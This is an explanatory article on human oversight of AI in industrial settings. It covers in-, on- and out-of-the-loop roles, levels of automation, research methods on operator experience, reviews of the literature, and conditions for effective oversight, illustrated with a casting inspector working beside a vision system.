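# Human Oversight of Industrial AI and the Experience of Operators

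## What operators do when AI enters industrial work

Human oversight of industrial AI means that a person monitors an AI system at a work site, judges whether something is wrong, and intervenes if it is. The AI may inspect products, predict breakdowns, recommend settings or run equipment. The sites include factories, process plants, warehouses and power stations. The person is usually an operator, someone whose job is to run, inspect or maintain equipment, rather than a manager or engineer who chooses or builds the AI.

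An inspector might work at the end of a line that makes metal castings. A camera photographs each casting, and a program trained on pictures of good and bad castings shows "pass" or "reject" on a screen. The inspector reads the verdict, looks at the part and drops it into one of two bins. This AI is decision support, meaning it recommends or predicts but does not act on the equipment. If the screen shows "reject" but the inspector finds only a smear of oil and passes the part, that is an override, a decision by the operator to act against the system's output.

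The plant could then connect the program to an air jet that blows rejects off the belt. The program would make the same mistakes as before, but each false reject would now remove a good part unless the inspector intervened first. The plant could also let the program adjust the furnace temperature when it finds more pores in the castings. This would be closed-loop control, in which software adjusts equipment directly from its own measurements. These changes would make the inspector's job rather different, even if the inspector still stood in the same spot.

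### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is the engineer's cycle of measuring, comparing the result with a target, adjusting and measuring again. With a human in the loop, the AI's output takes effect only after a person acts on it or approves it, as with the inspector and the two bins. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as with the air jet and a stop button. Pfister (2025) makes the same distinction in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, between systems that depend on people for decisions at key points and systems that run more autonomously under a supervisor who can take over.

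A person is out of the loop when the AI acts and nobody approves the action or can stop it. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) describes a five-step scale for software that builds statistical models. On the fourth step, the system acts and reports its progress, and the human can intervene at any time. On the fifth, the system makes every decision and the human is out of the loop.

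Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. If they are in the loop, the AI's output has no effect, and if they are on the loop, it goes ahead. This test also shows when an arrangement works differently in practice from how it is described. If the air jet fires a fifth of a second after the photograph, the inspector has a stop button but cannot use it in time for that casting.

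Industrial writers use the term "human in the loop" more loosely. *Human-in-Loop* (2023), a review of smart manufacturing from the University of Limerick, applies it to people who operate or merely monitor a system. The review also says that operators who only sign off results or set limits for the algorithm are not fully in the loop. *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration* (Piardi, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reserves "in the loop" for the shop floor and places managers who plan production "in the mesh". This distinction is based on rank and has little to do with who can stop the machine. A plant that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

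In supervisory control, an operator gives a computer instructions, watches it work, and steps in when needed. This overlaps with being on the loop, though a supervisor also plans the work. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan described a remotely operated manipulator in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the computer as it carried out the well-defined subtasks. Control-room operators worked this way with conventional automation long before machine learning. With machine learning, the computer's subtasks are no longer well-defined in the same sense. The inspection program works from examples instead of a full definition of a bad casting, so it is harder for its supervisor to know what it can and can't judge reliably.

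### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Most people now use the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases the levels and applies each one to the inspection station.

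| Level | What the computer does | At the inspection station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The inspector examines every casting unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists pass, rework, scrap and hold |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows rework and scrap |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows scrap |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The jet fires when the inspector presses a button |
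| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The jet fires after three seconds unless the inspector presses "keep" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The jet fires and the screen shows the reject |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The inspector can look up past rejects |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The screen shows only rejects that the program classes as unusual |
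| 10 | Acts without any reference to the person | The jet fires, with no display and no button |

The boundary between in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight lies between levels 5 and 6, where an operator's inaction starts to count as approval rather than refusal. Above that boundary, operators have progressively less control, mostly because they get less information and get it later.

A single number for a whole system hides differences between its parts, so Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) matches these stages to what a person does unaided, from sensing and perceiving to choosing and responding. At the inspection station, the camera and lights acquire the information and the trained program analyses it. The program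 typically produces a score, such as 0.83, and an engineer has chosen the threshold at which a score becomes a "reject". The threshold is part of the deciding stage, so an inspector who cannot change it has less say than the two bins suggest.

Some systems have very uneven profiles. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual body language in a client. The paper places it at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information but level 1 for deciding and acting, because the tool finds the unusual moments on its own and the coach works out what they mean. An average of "level 5 or 6" would not describe the coach's experience of using it.

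The split also has practical consequences. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* cites earlier research in which automating the first two stages improved people's performance even when the automation was only about 70% reliable. Automation of deciding and acting depends more heavily on people trusting it to the right degree. The 70% figure is old and comes from studies of automation in general, so it isn't a sound pass mark for a particular AI in a particular plant. The reasoning still seems sound, because a person can easily discard a poor hint but not an action that has already happened.

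The scale itself has also been criticized. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) cites Dekker and Woods, who object that lists of levels assume technology can replace people, and make design look like a matter of saying "abracadabra". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman objects that on a single scale, more automation always means less human control. He would measure the two separately and aim for high levels of both.

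The first objection applies less to the 2000 paper than to the way people use it, since Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Shneiderman's point holds up well at the inspection station. A plant could keep the air jet and also give the inspector an adjustable threshold and a tray where rejects wait for a second look, which would raise automation and control together. This has limits, because no design lets a person approve ten castings a second. The levels and stages are useful for describing who does what and when, but they are a poor guide for deciding it.

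### Four industrial uses

In **visual inspection**, AI automates the first two stages almost completely. It gives a verdict on each part, often with a score or a highlighted patch on the image. Deciding and acting can range from level 4, where the inspector sorts parts by hand, to level 7, where a jet automatically removes rejected parts and the screen reports it. The line speed commonly allows a few seconds per part, and sometimes much less. Many plants could give the inspector more time by having them check the reject bin afterwards. The inspector could then rescue good parts that the AI rejected, but would never see the bad parts that it passed.

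In **predictive maintenance**, software reads vibration, temperature or electrical current from a machine such as a pump and produces a warning, a probability of failure or an estimate of remaining life. A technician can open the pump, schedule a repair, wait, or dismiss the warning, and usually has days or weeks to choose. As with the coaching tool, the analysis is highly automated and a person does the physical work. *Enabling the human in the loop* (Emmanouilidis, Pistofidis and Bertoncelj, 2019) treats maintenance as a place to integrate human knowledge into production systems instead of eliminating it, by linking what maintenance staff know with automatic event detection. Technicians get little feedback on their decisions, since one who replaces a bearing early seldom finds out whether it would have failed.

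**Control-room AI** has two modes, and the same model can run in either. In advisory mode, it recommends a set point, the target value that an ordinary controller then holds, such as the temperature of a kiln. The operator enters the new value or keeps the old one, typically with minutes to decide, though a process disturbance can cut that to seconds. In closed-loop mode, the software repeatedly writes the set point itself, within limits that people have fixed. The operator can tighten the limits or switch the AI off and fall back on the conventional controllers. Switching from advisory to closed-loop mode moves the system from about level 4 to level 7 or higher.

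*Human-in-Loop* describes the highest level of automation, where the machine performs every task under normal conditions and the operator intervenes only in problems the machine cannot fix. These operators handle the hardest cases with the least practice, and they may lose skill and awareness during long stretches of watching. The review also warns that unresolved industrial alarms can overwhelm operators with alerts, so many other demands may compete for the time they appear to have.

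**Warehouse task software** sends instructions to a worker's handheld device or headset, such as which shelf to go to and which item to take. The worker can carry out the instruction, report an empty shelf or a damaged box, and in some systems skip the task. Changing the order or pace of the work usually takes a shift supervisor. The next instruction arrives within seconds. Because the software selects each task and the worker carries it out, the worker has the same role in the four-stage scheme as the air jet. Data about workers can also be misused, and Pfister names Amazon's tracking of its warehouse workers' performance as a prominent example. Whether an operator can oversee such a system depends first on whether they have any authority over it.

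### How common industrial AI is

China's National Bureau of Statistics reported on 19 October 2026 that the penetration rate of AI in key applications at larger manufacturers had passed one third (第一财经 [Yicai], *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3*, 2026). In September, a government research centre had put the rate for manufacturing at 34.2% in the first half of the year, up 5.5 percentage points (马 and 汪, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, Xinhua, 2026). The centre also found that 10.6% of larger manufacturers used large AI models. The penetration rates cover applications that the authorities count as important, and they do not show how many operators work beside an AI.

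Western surveys mostly count firms, and they suggest that AI reaches the office before the production line. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees, across all sectors, used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey and put adoption at about 18% of businesses in April 2026, with manufacturing among the slower sectors to adopt it. Firms that had adopted AI used it most for sales and marketing, and production and distribution were among the functions least likely to use it. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services, and that 4.6% of those used machine or computer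 vision. Fewer than one Canadian business in a hundred therefore had the kind of technology on the inspector's line, although this figure counts a corner shop and a car plant equally.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, the job as procedures and designers describe it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out. Almost everything so far in the account of levels and stages describes work as imagined, and so does Piardi and colleagues' list of operators' functions. In that list, operators watch the machines, handle alarms and detect malfunctions. They then make the final decision about what to do, even where software offers a diagnosis and possible solutions. They process, assemble, transport, inspect or repair, and afterwards they record what they did and add comments. The list is a reasonable statement of what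 a plant needs from its people, but it does not show how much of this work fits into a shift.

Suppose the inspector's written procedure requires her to check every reject. A casting arrives every four seconds, and she also clears jams and changes the labels, so she lets the rejects pile up and sorts them on the hour. She wipes the lens on humid mornings because she has noticed that the reject count rises with the damp, though no procedure mentions it. When she passes a part that the AI rejected, she often doesn't record the override, since that takes three screens. The log that the engineers read at the end of the month therefore overstates how often she and the AI agreed, putting it at 99%.

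That number could mean that the AI is very good, but it could equally mean that she has stopped looking or that recording a disagreement is too much bother. Some of her departures from the procedure are useful, since the line would run worse if she didn't wipe the lens. Designers also imagine how the AI will work, usually with a clean lens and the types of part that were in the training pictures.

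A manager can truthfully point to the procedure as evidence that a person checks each reject, but someone has to watch the line or ask the operator to find out whether that happens.

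## What research has asked and observed of operators

Operator experience is what operators notice, think and feel as they work with an AI system. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from what operators say and do, and sometimes from how their bodies react. *Exploring the Effects of Industry 4.0/5.0 on Human Factors* (Yahia, Magnani and colleagues, 2024) divides a worker's condition into physical, psychological and cognitive parts. At the casting station, the inspector's sore wrist would be physical, her irritation at false rejects would be psychological, and the effort of reading 900 verdicts an hour would be cognitive.

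Operators' experience of a system is also separate from how well they perform with it. The inspector could dislike a program that helps her catch more bad castings. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, cite a study of AI-assisted decisions in which people performed worse with the systems they liked and trusted most and found less demanding. A plant that chooses software by satisfaction survey might well choose a program that makes its operators perform worse.

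### Five methods and how they disagree

Interviews are the best way to learn an operator's reasons. An inspector can explain why she wipes a lens, while an observer would only see her do it. But she can't report what she never noticed, and she may choose her words carefully if she thinks her manager will read them.

On-site observation picks up habits that seem too ordinary to mention, such as letting rejects pile up until the hour. It is slow, so an observer usually sees only a few shifts on one line and may never see a serious fault. Operators also tend to follow the procedure more closely when someone is watching.

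With questionnaires, researchers can ask hundreds of people the same questions and compare plants or shifts, but they learn only about what they thought to ask. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, write that questionnaires about mental workload also interrupt the task, and that distorted memory affects the answers.

In a simulator trial, operators work on a copy of the system, so the researcher can give each of them the same fault at the same moment. The researcher knows the right response, and nobody gets hurt if an operator gets it wrong. But the operators know that no real product is at stake, and they usually expect something to go wrong during the trial.

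System logs cover months of ordinary work and don't depend on anyone's memory. They contain only what the system records, so they leave out what inspectors glanced at, the reasons for their decisions, and any override they didn't enter.

The inspector's log shows that she agrees with the AI 99% of the time, but on a questionnaire she might say she often disagrees with it. She could be passing oily parts without recording it, or following the AI's verdict without voicing her disagreement. The log and questionnaire don't show which she is doing, although in the second case she has more or less stopped overseeing the AI.

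Bach and colleagues describe a case, from drone control rather than a factory, in which two measures of workload disagreed. People controlling a swarm of small drones found a physical interface more mentally demanding than a digital one, but their heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, showed no increase in load. Pereira and colleagues call heart-rate variability a reliable proxy, but they also cite a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing mental workload across different workplaces. Heart data don't change whether an operator finds a control tiring, but they are useful for checking whether the interface strains people in ways they don't notice.

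### What the systematic reviews found

In a systematic review, researchers set their search terms and inclusion rules in advance, then account for the papers they keep and discard. Most reviews of industrial human-AI work use the labels Industry 4.0 and Industry 5.0. Industry 4.0 refers to manufacturing built on connected machines and data. The European Commission introduced Industry 5.0 in 2021 to give more weight to workers, sustainability and resilience.

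In *Defining Human-centredness*, Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026) searched for "human-centred" and its variants together with these labels and got more than 14,000 results. They then narrowed the search to papers with a form of the word "define" nearby. Of the 72 papers they kept, 60 still didn't define the term. The number of papers on human-centred industry is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone knows about the people who work in it.

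Pereira and colleagues looked for systems that sense a worker's state, such as fatigue, use it to change schedules or tasks, and let the worker respond to the change. They found no publicly documented and validated system that combines all three functions, but they did find systems with some of them. The RT-PROFASY platform combines physiological and production data, but only for managers to analyse afterwards. The CEPC controller adjusts the workflow in real time and lets a person override it, but receives no information about that person's condition. Whether workers would welcome such sensing is a separate question about job quality.

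This finding is limited because Pereira and colleagues mainly synthesised other reviews and left out proprietary systems, so a company could be running such a system without publishing anything. Their search also required a term such as "fatigue" or "cognitive load", so it could easily have missed a study of how inspectors override a vision system.

In *Human-centred AI in industry 5.0*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025) identified a gap closer to the subject of oversight. Trust in AI, autonomy, motivation and stress were under-represented in the articles they analysed. Empirical and non-empirical papers also differed widely in their theories and in the variables they considered. Experiments that do not measure motivation, for example, contribute little to theories about it. Yahia and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 review, had earlier looked only for empirical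 findings on how these technologies affect workers. Their search covered 19 years and yielded 15 articles, too few to compare the results properly or generalise from them.

*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (Risqi, Tjahjono and Palade, 2025) reviewed explainable AI, meaning AI that gives people reasons for its output, in systems with a person in the loop. A key gap was the lack of empirical work on generative AI, which could, for instance, explain a bearing alarm to a technician in ordinary sentences. The review concluded that a system has to fit the workflow and thinking of maintenance staff as well as perform well as a model. That seems right, but industrial writers use "human in the loop" loosely, so even a large number of papers under that heading may involve few technicians.

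Sajdak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Humans in the Manufacturing Sector*, found that most of the studies reviewed described the relationship between people and AI as cooperative or supportive. Thirteen studies used empirical methods, nine were conceptual and seven were case studies, with some overlap. Researchers chose the label "cooperative", and operators might not describe the relationship that way. Sajdak acknowledges that the analysis has not been validated in real workplaces.

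| Review | Subject and search | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | People using AI in safety-critical industries; four databases, January 2011 to April 2023 | 24 of 640 |
| Yahia and colleagues | Measured effects of Industry 4.0 and 5.0 technology on workers; Scopus, 2005 to 2023 | 15 |
| Passalacqua and colleagues | Human factors in work with AI and other Industry 4.0 technology | 67 |
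| Risqi and colleagues | Explainable AI with people in the loop for predictive maintenance; Scopus, ProQuest and EBSCO, 2019 to early 2025 | 63 |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Definitions of human-centredness in Industry 4.0 and 5.0; Scopus | 72 of 96 |
| Pereira and colleagues | Worker sensing, scheduling and worker feedback; five databases, 2018 to 2026 | 39 in the core pool |

Adding up the last column would be a mistake because the reviews overlap and some cite each other. For example, Pereira and colleagues draw on the review by Passalacqua and colleagues.

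### How many studies reached real operators

Bach and colleagues reviewed only studies that involved a system's intended users. None of the 24 studies was set in a factory or process plant. Seventeen were about healthcare, and the other seven covered construction, highway maintenance, robots, drones and driving.

Testing with intended users matters because other testers can miss problems. In one of the 24 studies, a social robot for people with Parkinson's disease did mostly well in tests with students, but many unforeseen problems appeared when patients tried it. Similarly, inspectors who wear gloves and have four seconds per part could struggle to check a vision system that engineering students find easy to check.

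Few of the systems were in regular use. Bach and colleagues graded each one on the nine-step technology readiness scale, and none reached step 9, which means a system proven in operation. Four were complete and qualified products at step 8, and 16 were at steps 3 or 4, which cover proofs of concept and technology validated in a laboratory. The grades describe the technology rather than where it was studied, so they give only a rough idea of how many studies took place outside a laboratory.

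At most eight of the 24 studies measured behaviour objectively, and probably fewer did, because the objective measures include heart rate and even the accuracy of the AI. Sixteen studies used only subjective measures, such as questionnaires and interviews, seven combined these with objective measures, and one used an objective measure alone. Some of the sixteen may still have involved watching people work, because Bach and colleagues class a researcher's observations as subjective.

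Measuring how people worked with AI tools produced findings that a questionnaire about whether they liked the tools would not have. Users of one tool for pathologists worked 35% more efficiently, while users of another took 77 seconds longer because they had to interpret and verify its output.

That review covered research up to April 2023, and later work has improved the evidence only a little. Pereira and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still mostly validate worker monitoring under controlled conditions, without the blocked views, changing light and unpredictable movement of a real factory. They do describe a 2024 study that predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers at a real manufacturing site. Its models performed markedly worse on a different demographic group, a problem that a study of one convenient group would miss. But the study was about fatigue, so it doesn't show how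 anyone oversees an AI.

Most studies are also short. Bach and colleagues identified seven factors that shape people's work with AI, but none included how long or how often people use it. They suggest this is because researchers typically study a single session or a limited period. An operator might use the same system for five years, and a short study would probably miss boredom, lost skill and the slow discovery of the system's weak spots.

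### Experts, managers and operators

Much of what is presented as evidence about operators comes from people who are not operators. Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg (2025), in *Cyber-physical Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, reviewed research on software-controlled machinery with a person in the loop. They then checked their conclusions in interviews with industry experts, who agreed on some points and differed fundamentally on others. Pereira and colleagues, who say the review covered 60 papers, describe this as a gap between how academics think about trust, oversight and control and how industrial experts "actually experience them".

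Clemmensen and colleagues interviewed experts in cyber-physical systems and report those experts' viewpoints, so "experience" is too strong a word here. They also conclude that the literature needs further development before industry experts can use it effectively, which suggests that the experts are people who design or specify systems. Such people may know a great deal about control rooms without having worked a shift in one. To treat their views as evidence of what operators experience, one would need to know that they had recently done the job with a similar system or were passing on evidence from people who had.

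Experts are better sources than operators on other matters. An engineer who has installed the same software at ten plants can compare them, and may know which projects the companies dropped, which no single operator is likely to know.

In *Augmented Workforce*, Moencks, Roth and colleagues (2022) offer a more direct test, because they asked people at different ranks about operator assistance systems. These range from diagnostic software to augmented-reality glasses and exoskeletons (powered or sprung frames that a worker wears). They interviewed nine people in strategic roles, including a plant director and a chief executive; six instructors who train industrial workers; and nine apprentices, who represented the operational level. They also observed training courses.

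The managers and other strategic interviewees expected people to stay at the centre of production. They saw assistance systems as help with mentally difficult work, such as following the standard procedure for a rare product variant or deciding which broken machine to deal with first. The apprentices leaned towards a future run largely by robots, and often thought of assistance as physical help. They were wary of exoskeletons and tended to prefer a separate robot doing the heavy lifting at a distance.

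The operators also strongly preferred to ask for help themselves. They didn't fully trust a system to judge when they needed it, and some wanted the chance to work a problem out. One said automatic help would make them "feel stupid", because sometimes they only needed to think. A manager who wants software to guide every operator through the standard procedure could easily buy something the operators resent, even if both sides say they favour assistance.

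Technicians appear less in this study. Three of the apprentices were training in maintenance, and some apprentices welcomed cognitive support, including diagnostic systems for predictive maintenance. Instructors and others predicted that software would identify what needed attention and leave the more complex repairs to highly qualified staff. This prediction doesn't show what experienced technicians would want from the software.

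Moencks and colleagues recommend that companies explain their human-centred intentions more clearly, so that operators don't misunderstand them and fear for their jobs. This seems too kind to the companies, because interviewees in the same study expected far fewer operators in component manufacturing and almost no operational role for people in inbound logistics. An apprentice who expects to lose work to automation may therefore have understood the plan correctly.

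The study has limits as evidence about operators. Apprentices are new to the job, and their interviews averaged about 21 minutes, compared with 36 for the instructors. The 32 hours of observation took place on training courses instead of production lines, and the published results don't separate what the researchers saw from what people told them. The interviews didn't concern a particular system, so people mostly described what they expected from technology. The study also predates 2022, and apprentices who have grown up with chatbots might now think less about exoskeletons. It is still useful evidence that people's answers differ by rank.

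Earlier research on assistance systems often left operators out. Moencks and colleagues classed only four of the 17 earlier works they examined as human-centric, meaning that workers or end users had explicitly taken part. In a separate review of 2,928 papers, *Human-Computer Interaction in Industry*, Moencks, Roth and colleagues (2022) identified 11 areas of application and 12 ways of assessing the value that the systems add, but these reveal little about what the systems are like to use.

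### The projects and people that studies miss

Researchers who visit plants where AI is running meet operators whose systems worked well enough to be kept. Where a company has scrapped a system, the operators who struggled with it have returned to their old routine, so researchers can no longer observe them using it. The interviews for *Augmented Workforce* provide some evidence of such cases. Participants said that companies had stopped projects on collaborative robots, which work close to people, and that digital projects often failed to pay back the investment. Moencks and colleagues found no evidence of quantified benefits from assistance systems, and were told that many companies had stopped developing them after disappointing results.

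Leaving out failures probably makes industrial AI look easier to work with than it is. Research can also make it look harder, since a plant may invite researchers in because its operators are complaining, while a dull, reliable system may go unstudied.

Researchers usually reach operators through their employer. A manager may choose who takes part, and will naturally think of people who are articulate and good-humoured. Temporary staff, night-shift workers and people who quit over the new system are less likely to be chosen. Even a freely chosen operator may hesitate to admit ignoring the AI if the procedure requires a check. Moencks and colleagues guaranteed anonymity and deliberately sought people with varied experience, but they don't say who put them in touch with the apprentices. Their interview guide ended with a request for further contacts, which is a practical way to find people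 but can keep a study within one circle of acquaintances.

Researchers could reduce these problems fairly easily by recruiting through unions or training colleges as well as employers, interviewing people who have left, and reporting how many operators refused to take part. They could also ask companies for a list of discontinued systems, although companies have little reason to provide one.

The evidence is also geographically narrow. *Enabling human-centric manufacturing* (2026), a review of human-machine collaboration, found that Industry 5.0 research is biased towards high-income Western countries. Bach and colleagues accepted only papers in English, as did Pereira and colleagues, so their searches excluded Chinese-language studies of Chinese factories.

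### What laboratory work can add

Laboratory researchers have a good reply to some of these complaints. Many things change at once in a plant. If defects fall after the AI arrives, the cause could be the AI, the new camera lights, a better batch of metal or new attention from management. More observation may not separate these causes. An experimenter can randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in results to the AI.

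*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024) reports that partially automated AI during training led to better motivation, engagement and skill acquisition. A plant would find this hard to discover from its own records, because it might give the less automated stations to its keenest trainees, whose skills would then be better whatever the software did.

Researchers also need laboratories to study some failures, because no plant manager would let them secretly feed false readings to a control-room operator, or risk cracked castings reaching a customer to test whether an inspector notices them.

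This reply is convincing about causes, but it doesn't make up for the choice of participants or the missing pressures of the job. An experiment can show that a highlighted image helps people find defects when they have time to look at it, but not whether inspectors on a given line have that time. The size of an effect may also differ on the line, since a volunteer who sees faults in a tenth of the parts will stay more alert than an inspector who sees one a week.

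Some of the trade-off is avoidable. An experiment can recruit people who do the job for a living, as one did with Siemens factory workers, and a plant can randomly assign shifts or lines to different versions of a system. Passalacqua and colleagues call for experiments that combine people's own reports with observation and physiological measures. In the casting inspector's case, researchers could add a few known bad parts on randomly chosen shifts, catch them before they leave the plant, compare her actions with the log, and ask her what she saw. She would have to agree beforehand, and the plant would have to promise not to use her misses against her.

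## What a person needs to oversee an AI system

Many people who work beside an AI watch it without judging its output, or have no way to intervene, so a plant can have an operator at every station and still have very little oversight.

### Use, audit and presence

A casting inspector uses an AI system when she reads its "reject" verdict and puts the part in the reject bin. She oversees the system when she also checks the verdict against the part and is ready to overrule it. An observer couldn't tell which she was doing until she disagreed with the system.

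An engineer who audits last month's log may find that the program rejected too many oily parts, but by then the plant has melted them down. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) still count such an audit as oversight if it leads to a change that prevents future harm, such as retraining the model. They call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs, and they add a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts. An audit whose findings nobody acts on would fit none of these categories.

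A person overseeing an AI system needs to be able to influence it, though mere presence is easily mistaken for oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) rule out people who can only watch and people who have only "pseudo-options", choices that seem to influence the system but make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A button that halts the whole foundry is still a real option, even if the inspector would need a very good reason to press it.

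Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, defines oversight more narrowly. He argues that a human in the loop is part of the system that makes the decision, and that an overseer has to be outside that system and have the authority to change it. On this view, the inspector with the two bins isn't an overseer, but the production manager who watches her results might be. He has a point, since a tired inspector can't be relied on to notice that she is tired. But Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that one person can hold at once, which describes the casting station better, because the inspector is the only person who sees both the verdict and the part.

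### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the job. Someone who works beside an assembly robot may need a stop button or manual controls, while someone who reads an AI system's recommendations may only need to be free to ignore them.

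**Epistemic access** means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to tell when a risk is present and which action would reduce it. She doesn't need to know everything about the system.

**Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. People lack it when they are badly short of sleep, or when their job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, so it depends on the work as well as the person. Sterz and colleagues count a reflex as self-controlled, so an operator who reflexively hits the stop button just before a robot strikes a coworker has exercised oversight.

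**Fitting intentions** means the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their proper weight. An inspector who no longer cares what leaves the plant fails this condition even if she meets the other three.

Sterz and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean the first three conditions together, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. If a plant takes away an operator's power or knowledge, it also removes the grounds for blaming her.

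The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because the amount needed depends on the risk. It is also rather hard to apply in advance. If an inspector misses a cracked casting, we can say afterward that she lacked epistemic access to the crack, but nobody could have predicted this from her job description. To use the conditions as more than a checklist, a plant would have to measure which defects its inspectors catch.

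Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Accountability can do both. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report after each override, they may leave a wrong output alone. The three screens that the inspector has to fill in are a smaller burden of the same kind. A badly designed job can also lead people to make the opposite error and override correct outputs to feel needed.

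### Oversight as a loop

The four conditions describe the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes the activity. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people and the AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch over that work and can change it. The overseer goes round a loop of four steps:

1. **Monitor:** gather information about what the AI and its surroundings are doing.
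2. **Assess risk:** compare that information with the goals of oversight, such as safety.
3. **Decide:** choose an intervention, or choose to do nothing.
4. **Intervene:** correct an output, stop the process or pass the problem to someone else.

The intervention changes the task layer, and the overseer monitors the result, which starts the loop again. On a damp morning, for example, the inspector notices more rejects than usual. She judges that the program is probably scrapping good parts, decides that the lens is the most likely cause, and wipes it. She then watches the reject count to see whether she was right. If it doesn't fall, she can tell the engineer, whose own loop runs over weeks and can end in a new threshold or a retrained model.

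Monitoring and intervention can each fail at several points. Monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. The inspector may overlook a falling confidence score on her screen, or notice it and wrongly attribute it to a harmless change of alloy. Intervention requires that she can act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness, and that some action is feasible at that moment. She may have the authority to stop the furnace, but stopping it may be too expensive to justify on a suspicion.

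Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three goals for human oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the most demanding goal, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Plants rarely state which one they expect, and an inspector who could manage a handover might be unable to detect errors or achieve synergy.

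The framework comes with a template for writing down who monitors what and who may intervene. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the work to the other. None of the cases involved a factory. The exercise showed that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but it did not show that oversight then improves.

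### The inspector on a paced line

Suppose the inspector sorts castings into two bins. A casting arrives every four seconds, and the AI system's verdict appears as the part reaches her. She has causal power over each casting, because nothing happens to it until she drops it into a bin. But her power is narrow, because she can't change the system's threshold and has to correct the same mistake again and again.

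The arrangement fails on epistemic access. She has four seconds to read the screen, pick up the part, turn it over and let it go. If a proper look takes ten seconds, she can examine at most two castings in five, and she doesn't know which two most need it. Under special lighting, the camera may also detect hairline cracks that she couldn't see however long she looked.

The operator lacks the knowledge she needs even at the first casting, whereas her self-control and intentions weaken over time. She can concentrate at the start of the shift, but her attention probably drifts later, especially if the program is usually right. Her intentions may hold up for years, but they come under strain if the plant pays a bonus for throughput.

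Which requirement for oversight fails first depends on the equipment. With the fast air jet, it is causal power, because even an inspector who recognises every bad verdict instantly can't act in time. A warehouse worker who can't refuse the software's next instruction never had causal power. A maintenance technician has days to act and full authority over the pump, but may know too little to judge a warning about a bearing that still sounds healthy.

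The remedy depends on which condition fails first, since fixing one does little for another. A course on staying alert wouldn't give the inspector more than four seconds to look, and a second stop button wouldn't help her see the crack. Setting doubtful castings aside in a tray for a slower look would give her the time she needs, but only if the program could tell which castings were doubtful and someone had time to empty the tray.

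### "A person can override it, so its errors will be caught"

Managers and vendors often defend a system by pointing to the person who can override it. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. The operator looks at the output and at the thing it describes.
2. She can tell a wrong output from a right one.
3. She can act before the error takes effect.
4. She is willing to act.
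5. Her overrides remove more errors than they add.

Her ability to override the system supports only the third premise, and only if the override works in time. The other premises are about people and their work, and any of them could be false at a given plant.

The fifth is easy to overlook. Suppose the program gets 18 of its 900 verdicts wrong in an hour, and an attentive, willing inspector corrects nine of them. If she also overturns 1% of the 882 correct verdicts, she adds about nine errors, and the total stays about the same.

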